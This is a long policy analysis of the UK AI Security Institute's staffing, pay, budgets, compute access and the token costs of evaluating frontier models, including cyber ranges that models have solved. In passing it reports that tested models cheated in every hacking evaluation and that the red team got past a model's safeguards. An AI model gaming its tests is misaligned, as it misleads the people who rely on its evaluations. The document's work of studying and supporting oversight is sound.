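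AISI's pay is hard to compare with the labs' because the labs often leave salaries out of their job adverts, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when The Stack looked in 2023. The Stack cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million, though presumably only a few earned that much. At 2026 exchange rates, $1 million is about £750,000, roughly three times what AISI offered its chief research officer and five times its top technical salary. The gap for the most sought-after people is probably wider now.

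AISI therefore pays enough for someone with a London mortgage to take a government job, but it cannot outbid AI companies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, says that many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join.

### From 30 researchers to more than 100

AISI's early hiring targets varied. In February 2024, Hogarth wrote of reaching 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. On the same day, according to UKTN (2024), DSIT said it would aim to triple a team of 24, which would have meant about 72.

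Between May 2024 and June 2026 the technical team more than tripled, to over 100. By then AISI had about 200 people in all, with the rest working on policy, operations and national security. The Indian Express reports "roughly 100 employees", probably counting only technical staff.

Class approvals can explain at most some of the first 30 hires, since the pilot only began in 2024. They probably mattered more for later ones. Fifteen senior appointments in about half a year is a lot for a technical team of this size, and without the pilot AISI would have needed the regulator's agreement to each one. It is unclear how many of these people would have joined anyway through the slower process.

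### Who came, and what they had done before

Geoffrey Irving, who became research director and later chief scientist, had the longest record in AI. He had led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and, before that, the Reflection Team at OpenAI. LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, reports in its profile *Geoffrey Irving* that he also co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. He had also worked on computational physics and geometry, some of it at Pixar. In *Why I joined AISI*, written after he started there, Irving encouraged other technical people to join too, arguing that coordination was important and short of resources.

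Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Her experience would have been more useful for understanding how a lab makes decisions than for designing a cyber test. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that she also became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025, splitting her time between Downing Street and AISI. From then on, labs that dealt with Leung as AISI's chief technology officer were dealing with someone who also reported to the prime minister, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of expertise from that of political backing.

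Chris Summerfield, another research director, was a professor at Oxford who studied how people and machines learn.

Some influential people at AISI had not built their careers in labs. Xander Davies, the head of its red team, is a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer in August 2026, had worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees before joining the taskforce in 2023. According to his official biography, he later led AISI's research and evaluation teams.

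### Who left

AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, so the evidence on departures is mostly about its leaders. The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page named six of them in March 2025: Irving, Leung, Summerfield, Hogarth, the founding director Oliver Ilott, and Yarin Gal, a third research director. By October 2026 at least three of the six had left their posts or said they would.

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Ilott was promoted within DSIT in 2025. Adam Beaumont replaced him, and de Zoete replaced Beaumont within about a year. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

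Irving explained his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website in 2026. He called AISI his favourite job so far but said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and to start an alignment research non-profit. In October AISI was inviting expressions of interest in a research director role.

Brigit Goebelbecker also left the institute, after working on strategy with its executives for two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced that she would run the foundation from October 2026.

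None of these senior staff went to a frontier lab, which is mildly reassuring about AISI's independence. But there are only a handful of them, and several left for family or personal reasons. Engineers in their twenties and thirties may behave differently, especially when their contracts run out in 2027.

AISI's technical leadership may also remain less stable than the rest of its leadership. AISI expects a new director to stay for at least three years but a chief research officer for only one, and neither expectation is legally binding.

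### Skill or acquaintance?

The trust that CEPA attributes to hiring from the labs could come from the researchers' skill or from their personal connections. Former lab researchers know how developers build models and which results the labs' engineers would find useful, so they improve the institute's tests. They also have former colleagues at the labs, who may take their calls regardless of the quality of the tests.

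AISI had begun its first pre-release test, probably of Google's Gemini Ultra, by early February 2024. Irving had agreed in December 2023 to leave Google DeepMind for the institute, but he didn't officially start until April and spent the months in between travelling and wandering around London. So his skill as a tester can't explain that first access. His connections might have helped, or Google may have been encouraged that someone it respected was about to join. But Google DeepMind had promised access in June 2023, so his move may have made no difference.

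The Mythos case seems to support skill over old friendships as the reason for AISI's access. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model from Anthropic for safety testing in April 2026, although its two best-known recruits from the labs, Irving and Leung, had come from Anthropic's competitors. If friendships decided access, OpenAI and Google would probably be much more generous than Anthropic. This evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and some of AISI's less senior staff came from Anthropic.

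The red team is the clearest evidence that skill matters on its own. Davies had no career at a lab to draw on, yet his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and he says companies try to fix what the team finds. Labs have reason to want these findings whether or not they like the people who produce them. But this only explains why a lab would use AISI's results, some of which AISI could have got by testing a product already on sale. To share an unreleased model, a lab must also trust AISI to keep it secure and be discreet about it, and knowing someone there personally could help.

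Leung stepped back in the same month that the White House asked labs to hold models back from AISI, so any loss of access that autumn would be hard to attribute to her absence. Without that overlap, her departure and Irving's could have helped show whether access depended on them personally or on the team's skill, since access that depended on the team should have lasted after they left.

If knowing people at the labs does matter, it could also make AISI less independent. Staff may go easier on a former employer, or on a future one. The 24-month contracts make this worse, since staff on them will soon need another job and the labs pay the most. AISI seems aware of the tension, as it advertised for a chief research officer who could build "relationships, trust and credibility" with the labs while keeping the independence a public institution needs.

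The Mint column replies that AISI has no commercial stake in the results and is based in London, away from Silicon Valley's money and beliefs. People who took a pay cut to work on AI risks are also unlikely to have joined to please the labs. A tester who wants a job at a lab has good reason to find serious faults, because the lab would be hiring them for that skill. By May 2026, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, which would be surprising if the labs had captured it.

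This is a fairly good answer to the fear that testers won't look hard enough, but it gives less assurance that they would say publicly what a lab would prefer to keep quiet. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. According to the same column, they discuss their worries about new AI systems in private, and many of them want more government intervention.

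## 2025: a multi-year budget, public supercomputers and the companies' far larger spending

In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, promised AISI £240 million in the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. This would give AISI a steady budget to pay the people it had recruited. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI in Britain. AISI's share was 12%, and the programme also covered more public supercomputers and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. As in 2023, ministers paid for safety testing out of a larger fund whose main purpose was economic growth.

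### Four figures for one institute

Press reports and official pages variously put AISI's funding at £100 million, £240 million, £66 million a year and £360 million. These sums cover different periods, and some of them overlap.

The £100 million from April 2023 also had to fund the taskforce's other work, so it is only an upper limit on what the first testers had to spend.

DSIT (2025) published a plan in October 2025 that divides the £240 million into four equal annual budgets of £60 million, from 2026–27 to 2029–30. (The British financial year runs from April to March.) The £66 million was the allocation for the preceding year, 2025–26. AISI's website describes it as funding "per financial year", but under DSIT's plan AISI would get that amount only once.

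DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* then raised AISI's budget for that year by £3 million, to £69 million. In May 2026, DSIT put the 2026–27 budget at £60 million, as planned, which was 13% less than the revised 2025–26 figure. The £240 million announced in June 2025 was therefore a slight cut, though it had sounded like a large new investment.

| Financial year | AISI's funding | What the figure is |
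|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | No separate figure | £100 million announced for the taskforce, which had other jobs too |
| 2024–25 | No separate figure | DSIT recorded no research spending under AISI's name |
| 2025–26 | £66 million, later £69 million | Allocation, then revised plan |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Plan |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Plan |

DSIT explains the gap in 2024–25 by saying that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", but the institute opened in November 2023 and was testing models throughout 2024–25. DSIT probably meant that AISI first had its own line in the research budget in April 2025, and that its earlier costs were recorded elsewhere. When DSIT allocated the £66 million, it called the money "continued investment", which also suggests earlier spending.

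The £360 million is the hardest figure to explain. The New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in spring 2026 describes AISI as "backed by 360 million pounds of government money" but gives no breakdown. The £100 million and the £240 million add up to £340 million, or £406 million with the £66 million included. Six years at £60 million would make exactly £360 million, but AISI's budget for 2025–26 was higher than £60 million. The £240 million plus the extra £120 million that the government announced in October 2026 also makes £360 million, but the newspaper published its figure months before that announcement. It is safer not to use the figure. The plans that existed in mid-2026 add up to £309 million for April 2025 to March 2030.

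AISI's £240 million from 2025 is the total of its yearly funding over the following four years. A column in Mint credited the institute with that sum "and an annual budget of about £66 million", as if the £240 million were a lump sum on top of its yearly funding.

### Plans, commitments and money spent

Every figure in the table is planned spending. DSIT warned in October 2025 that its research figures were a guide and would not necessarily match the outturn, the government's term for money actually spent. It also reserved the right to move money between years, reallocate programmes' unspent money, and cut investments that weren't delivering.

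Parliament doesn't protect AISI's budget either. MPs vote on DSIT's spending in broad totals, such as £14.5 billion of capital spending in 2025–26. DSIT publishes AISI's figure separately, at the request of a parliamentary committee, and says the table containing it "does not represent a firm spending commitment". AISI's budget also wasn't among those DSIT listed in May 2026 as ring-fenced, which means that DSIT needs the Treasury's permission to spend savings from them on anything else.

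The £240 million is therefore a political commitment that ministers could reduce without a new law or a separate vote. So far, DSIT has budgeted the amount it promised for the first year. Cutting a settlement they announced so publicly would also be awkward for ministers.

Being classified as research probably helped AISI pay higher salaries, and it also gave AISI a longer planning period. The 2025 Spending Review did not set DSIT's day-to-day budget for 2029–30, but DSIT could publish research plans for that year.

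### What four years of funding makes possible

The October 2025 plan was DSIT's first multi-year research budget since 2022, according to *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) by CaSE, a British group that campaigns for science funding. CaSE welcomed the "greater long-term security and ability to plan" that such budgets bring to British research in general. AISI has particular reasons to want both.

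Multi-year funding helps AISI offer longer staff contracts. The senior specialists it hired in 2025 through the Civil Service Commission's exemption were given 24-month contracts. A manager with money for only one year would be offering jobs that the budget might not cover. With funding planned to March 2030, AISI can offer a two-year contract as late as March 2028 and expect to pay for all of it, which matters when the candidate has a better-paid offer from a lab.

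Building tests also takes time. For a simulated company network, for example, engineers have to design it, check that a skilled human can get through it and repair it when a model finds an unintended shortcut. The test becomes more useful when AISI runs it on several generations of models, because AISI can then measure how fast they are improving. A team that had to justify its funding every year would have good reason to favour quick tests that produced results within that year.

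This stability also helps the labs. A lab has to decide what testers may see, how they will keep the model secure and whom they should call when they find a fault. Those arrangements are easier to justify if the lab can reuse them for its next model.

But the budget stays at £60 million a year and does not rise with inflation. If inflation ran at 2%, the fourth year's budget would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. DSIT's overall research budget, by contrast, is due to grow in real terms. DSIT plans to increase the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, from £220 million to £400 million over the same four years.

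DSIT says AISI's money is "to maintain current operations", but it is unclear how AISI would do this with 13% less than in 2025–26. That year may have included one-off costs, or AISI may have had to save elsewhere. Either way, ministers in 2025 were planning for an institute that stayed about the same size while the models it tested became more capable.

Technical salaries probably take up less of the budget than AISI's reputation for high pay suggests. If 100 technical staff earned £145,000, the top of the advertised range, their pay would come to £14.5 million before pension and tax contributions, about a quarter of a £60 million budget. The rest has to cover another hundred or so staff, equipment, the cost of running models and outside research. AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, though that may include partners' money.

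### What "£1.5 billion of compute" means

AISI says on its website that it has "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure is the value of national supercomputing projects that other researchers also use, not AISI's own money. It is 25 times AISI's annual budget and about five times the total the government had planned to give it between 2025 and 2030.

The AI Security Institute names two such projects, the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme, which aims to build a computer capable of a billion billion calculations a second. It doesn't explain how it calculated the total. DSIT's annual report (2026) mentions £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource 20-fold, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Spending Review included up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University. Together these come to up to £1.75 billion, so the claim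 is plausible as a measure of public investment, although the institute may have counted different projects.

The government described the Edinburgh machine as a resource for scientists at every British university. AISI's priority presumably lets it go ahead of some of them in the queue. The amount of computing time it gets can't be inferred from the value of the hardware, because a user with priority at a £1.5 billion facility might use a large part of it or hardly any.

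AISI had been testing unreleased models for about 17 months when Isambard-AI, the AI Research Resource's supercomputer in Bristol, was launched in July 2025. DSIT expected capital spending in its digital economy unit to rise by £150 million in 2026–27, mainly because of the Sovereign AI programme and the continuing expansion of public computing capacity.

AISI doesn't say on its website what it runs on Isambard-AI, but several of its listed research areas would suit a public supercomputer. They include alignment and control, the study of how to oversee a model that may not behave as its makers intend. AISI also studies whether models recognise when they're being tested and change their behaviour. Researchers working on these subjects would want to examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it, or deliberately give it a hidden flaw to see whether a test detects it.

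All of that requires the weights. Some developers publish theirs, and AISI can copy these models onto any sufficiently powerful machine. It can then run a model for as long as the machine is available, remove its safeguards and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same version. AISI doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't observe the tests.

A closed model, by contrast, runs on its developer's computers while AISI tests it. AISI's software sends the model a task, and the model replies. If the task is to break into a simulated network, the reply might be a command, which AISI runs on the network before sending back the result. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. AISI needs its own computers to run the network and score the test. But because the developer runs the model, it can slow, cap or end the test, regardless of the size of the supercomputer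 in Bristol.

Even if a lab agreed to hand over its weights, it would probably want AISI to keep them in a secure government facility with far fewer users than a university supercomputer.

A later offer shows the same dependence. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic offered a planned British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At the companies' prices, the credits are worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget, but they pay for the use of models the companies still control.

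Public supercomputers can still help AISI's standing indirectly. If its researchers use a public model to develop a better way of detecting deception, a lab may want them to try it on an unreleased one. However, methods that work on public models may fail on closed ones that are more capable or trained differently, and AISI has to ask the lab for access to find out.

### Sixteen hours of revenue

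Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, it would bring in as much as AISI's £66 million (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) in roughly 16 hours, and as much as the £60 million budget for 2026–27 in about 15 hours.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because a run rate is what a company would receive in a year if its recent revenue continued, while AISI's budget is what the institute can spend.

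Operating costs are a better comparison. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. AISI's £66 million is about 0.7% of that. AISI also tests models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the £66 million is an even smaller fraction of the three companies' combined spending.

The $12 billion covers the whole company, and CNA doesn't separate the cost of compute from pay, or safety research from everything else. Most of a lab's work has no equivalent at AISI, which doesn't train frontier models or serve millions of customers. A more useful comparison would be between AISI's budget and what Anthropic spends on testing its models for dangers. If Anthropic had devoted 1% of its operating expenses to such tests, it would have spent $120 million, more than AISI's entire budget.

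The gap is also likely to grow. The New York Times reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. AISI's planned budget is the same in 2029–30 as in 2026–27.

One conclusion is that AISI can't keep up. It competes with the labs for staff, and according to the same report, many of its staff gave up pay packages worth several million dollars. At $2 million each, 44 such people would have used up AISI's whole budget for 2025–26. It also has to cover several companies at once, each releasing new models on its own schedule.

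The opposing view is that AISI doesn't need to match a lab's spending, because testing a model costs far less than training one. The lab pays for the data, researchers, months of computing and failed attempts, and AISI tests the finished or nearly finished model. A small team can then find problems the developer missed, as AISI's red team did with ChatGPT's safeguards.

Which view is right depends on what the government wants AISI to establish. A tester needs to break a model's safeguards only once to prove that they can fail, and AISI has done so with every leading model it has tested. A budget of £60 million seems to be enough for that. To show that a model cannot do something dangerous, AISI has to try many methods, give the model plenty of time and tools, and still accept that a better-funded attacker might succeed where it did not. More money helps throughout this work, and each thorough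 test costs more as models become able to work on longer tasks.

The size of AISI's budget is unlikely to persuade labs to cooperate, since a company that spends $12 billion a year could hire more testers itself. Labs are more likely to cooperate in return for things that are hard to buy, such as knowledge drawn from classified sources, comparisons with rivals' unreleased models or a verdict that the public will believe. AISI's budget pays for some of the people who provide these things.

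Events in 2025 and early 2026 are consistent with this. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists access agreements with "the major frontier developers" among AISI's achievements, along with tests of more than 30 models and the growth of its technical team. These could be a sign that funding brings access, since AISI had more money that year than the settlement would later provide. However, AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, the month the lower budget took effect. A 13% cut that leaves the team in place is too small and too recent to show much about whether funding affects access. At most, it suggests that a lab's decision to share a model doesn't depend on year-to-year changes in AISI's budget.

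## What testing a leading model costs in compute and staff time

Whether £60 million a year is enough for AISI depends largely on what its tests cost. A model uses computing power each time it attempts a task, and people have to build the tasks and interpret the results.

Labs charge for their models by the token, a fragment of a word. An AI agent uses tokens for everything it reads and writes while working on a task. Testers usually set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. If the model reaches the limit before solving the task, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was close to solving it.

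A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks a skill or that the tester stopped it too soon. If AISI can't tell which, it may underestimate the danger. The lab that made the model can run the same tasks for longer, and would have little reason to respect a tester whose scores were too low.

### How success rises with the token budget

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, presented early evidence of the problem in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced in March 2026. Each organisation gave a selection of its private hacking tasks to models released by the end of November 2025, and allowed much longer attempts than testers usually do. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, and Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once, AISI also used a tool that condensed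 the earlier part of each attempt.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra room than older ones. On average, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, which can be written as:

S(T) ≈ a + b × log₂(T)

Here T is the number of tokens allowed per attempt, S(T) is the average success rate, a is a constant that depends on the model and the tasks, and b is the gain from each doubling of T.

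AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. This 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Under the formula, raising the model's success rate from 5% to 15% would mean increasing the budget from 2 million tokens to just over 7 million, while the same 10-point gain from 30% to 40% would mean increasing it from 50 million to about 180 million.

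The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and may level off well before that. AISI also warned that its samples were too small to estimate the models' true success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate a model's skill from the effect of the software around it.

### Where a larger budget helps

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models ten attempts at each of 398 tasks from five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), nearly 24,000 attempts in all. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether its answer was right and could submit another if it wasn't. In the other half, it could also submit another answer but learned only that its answer had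 been saved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks done with typed commands | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
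| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Testers already give software tasks large compute budgets, so the small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro don't mean that these tasks need little compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%.

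HealthBench is the exception, because a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference there. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A model answering a medical question has little to check its answer against.

Even there, more compute had some use. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten short attempts instead of using them all on one long one, the chance of getting at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. Someone would still have to pick out the good answer, so this result is a better guide to what a model can do at its best than to what a patient would get from it.

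For hacking, the study reused AISI's earlier results. Ten models had attempted a set of 71 short tasks, and all were still improving at 50 million tokens. Five models had also used up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of them were still improving at the limit. The oldest seemed to have got stuck, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps on average.

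### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared how long tasks take skilled people with how many tokens AI agents need for them. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals. For each task, it took the cheapest success by any agent, so that one model's wastefulness wouldn't distort the result. The relationship was roughly a power law:

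C ≈ k × h^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

C is the number of tokens, h is the time a skilled person would need, and k is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α is 1.0, and about 60% more if α is 0.7.

AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. These round figures rise more steeply than even growth in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1.0), so they are useful only for orders of magnitude. The Last Ones, which represents about 20 hours of human work, fits the middle of the range. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour of human work.

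AISI describes the power law as forthcoming work and says that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The data may also be biased because it includes only tasks that some agent solved. Tasks that need more tokens than the testers allowed are missing, so the true relationship could be steeper.

If the power law is roughly right, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, including the complex attacks that governments worry about most. AISI measured this with the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it would take a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its short hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

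The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. An institute that could afford only the smaller budget would tell ministers they had more time to prepare than they did.

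### An illustrative bill

Suppose AISI gives a new model ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks, or 780 attempts in all. This example takes its price from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test as of December 2026. On that test, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens.

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the 780 attempts could use up to 1.95 billion tokens, at a cost of about $4,500. Raising the cap to 100 million for the same tasks and number of attempts would allow up to 78 billion tokens, at a cost of about $179,000.

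Prices vary enormously between models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. It cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose developers publish the weights. Applying those prices to the same example gives these upper limits:

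| Model | Price per million tokens | Cap of 2.5 million | Cap of 50 million | Cap of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | $2.30 | $4,500 | $90,000 | $179,000 |
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $0.85 | $1,700 | $33,000 | $66,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $0.46 | $900 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $0.012 | $23 | $460 | $930 |

These figures are illustrations, not AISI's actual bills. They assume every attempt runs to the token limit, but an agent that solves a task early stops using tokens. In the March 2026 study, which used older models, the average attempt cost AISI about $10 under a 50-million-token limit, and every attempt cost less than $60. At $10 each, 780 attempts would cost $7,800.

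A small token budget can be enough for ranking models, even when it leads testers to badly underestimate what the models can do. When AISI compared open and closed models in 2026, it gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It then tried 96 tasks with a cap of 50 million, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

### What it took to build Zero Energy

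A larger token budget also makes a test obsolete sooner. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May 2026 that, without a token cap, models would succeed so often on AISI's short hacking tasks that researchers could no longer calculate a reliable time horizon. AISI then needs harder tests, which take staff time to build.

AISI began with hacking puzzles published by others. By February 2025 it was moving to custom-built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which testers measure a model's ability to carry out an attack. In a talk that month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker would face. Custom ranges are better on all these counts but take much more work.

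Zero Energy is the most demanding of AISI's cyber ranges so far. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no planted way in. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, helped review the network's security design. AISI said the range took five months to design, build and secure, The Jakarta Post reported.

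AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

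GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The median run of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost less than half as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model might improve them. But it also gave reasons why the models might do worse against a real company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was disabled. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

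A setup error made the cyberattack test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. AISI's own review missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute plans a corrected version in which models start either outside the network or inside it. This will make the result easier to interpret but take more of the specialists' time.

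### When labour is scarce and when compute is

The 12 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra probably cost around $2,000 in tokens. The five months of work that preceded them cost far more. Even one engineer at the bottom of AISI's technical pay scale would earn about £27,000 ($36,000) in that time, enough to pay for more than 200 median runs. Several specialists must have worked on the range, including some from outside AISI, so the actual staff cost was probably much higher.

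Skilled labour is the scarce input for a test like this. A hundred times as many runs would have made little difference to AISI's budget, but every run needed a working network that was hard to break into.

AISI can reuse the range, so the labour cost per model depends on how long the test remains useful. If no model could solve a range for two years, AISI could spread its cost over many releases. The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use it to compare models' speed and cost, and plans to try it on models from other companies, but can no longer use success or failure on it to distinguish the two strongest OpenAI models.

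AISI can buy some of this labour if it is short of in-house builders. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, includes a note from AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks, which tested seven models on two custom-built ranges. But SpecterOps also advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, and a lab could presumably hire the company too, though it would find a review by the NCSC harder to buy.

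After a test, staff have to check that the model's successes are genuine, because AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A 15-hour attempt leaves them much more to read than a 15-minute one. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. Such tools save time, but evaluators still need to know enough about hacking to recognise a shortcut.

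Compute matters more when AISI reuses a broad set of existing tasks. Once it has built 78 hacking tasks and the software to score them, testing another model requires little new design work, and most of the extra cost is tokens. In the illustrative example, the highest bill for one model is $179,000 (about £135,000), nearly as much as AISI's best-paid engineers earn in a year. Testing 20 models at that price would cost £2.7 million, or 4.5% of AISI's annual budget, and would cover only hacking, one of the dangers AISI tests for.

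AISI could afford this, but not for every kind of test on every model, so it looks for ways to use fewer tokens. It has released optstop, software that ends a set of runs once the result is precise enough and continues sets whose results are still uncertain. It is also trying to use short, cheap runs to predict how a model would do with a large budget. In the June study, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. If every attempt had run to its limit, the study would have used about 329 billion tokens, or about $760,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price.

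Skilled staff can therefore make up for some missing compute by working out which runs to skip. Compute is a poorer substitute for skill, because extra tokens won't fix a badly designed test and may only give a more precise answer to the wrong question.

Some useful work needs little compute or staff time. In July 2026, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for security weaknesses in their own research platform, and AISI said the whole project cost under £1,000 in tokens. The engineers still had to understand the findings and judge whether they were real.

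Time can also be scarce. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. If all 12 Zero Energy runs took place then, some must have overlapped, because running them one after another would have taken more than four days. Overlapping runs require several working copies of the simulated network and enough capacity on OpenAI's computers to serve them all at once. A lab that provided a model only two days before launch could rule out most 42-hour tests without refusing access.

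### Who pays for the tokens

The published costs don't show who paid. According to Diario TI, the $168 reflects OpenAI's public prices, which any customer would pay. A lab could charge AISI the same prices, offer a discount or waive the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered credits to the planned biosecurity laboratory, which suggests they are willing to subsidise public bodies, but not that AISI has a similar arrangement.

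Free credits would save AISI at most 4.5% of its budget in the 20-model example, which would be welcome but hardly decisive. They would also cost the lab very little. A bill of $179,000 is about 0.0015% of the $12 billion that Anthropic spent on operations in 2025, so the price of the tokens would be a weak reason for a lab to refuse to let AISI test a model. A shortage of computing capacity just before a launch would be a more plausible reason.

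Credits could do more harm to AISI's independence, because a lab that decides how many free tokens AISI gets also influences how capable its model appears. If the lab paid for only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's estimated time horizon could be 2 hours instead of 14, even though the lab hadn't interfered in the test. AISI would know that the result was a lower bound, but a minister reading a summary might not.

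Paying the full price would let AISI buy more tokens, but the developer could still limit its use of a closed model. AISI has more freedom with open models, and ran those in its 2026 comparison through other providers. However, those models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its hacking tests.

A lab would help more by agreeing in advance to a minimum number of tokens, whoever paid for them. AISI is working out what it calls "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets and reporting how testers set the limits. Otherwise, AISI could rate one lab's model as more dangerous than a rival's only because that lab gave it more credits, which allowed longer testing.

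## What other countries' institutes obtained with less money or more legal power

AISI's £60 million a year pays for tests that most governments' institutes could not afford to build. If AISI gets access to unreleased models because of that money, institutes with less money should get access to fewer of them. CAISI is a problem for this explanation, since it has agreements with five American AI companies on about an eighth of AISI's budget. The European Union is a test of whether legal power helps, because its AI Office can demand information by law and AISI can't.

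### Seven institutes side by side

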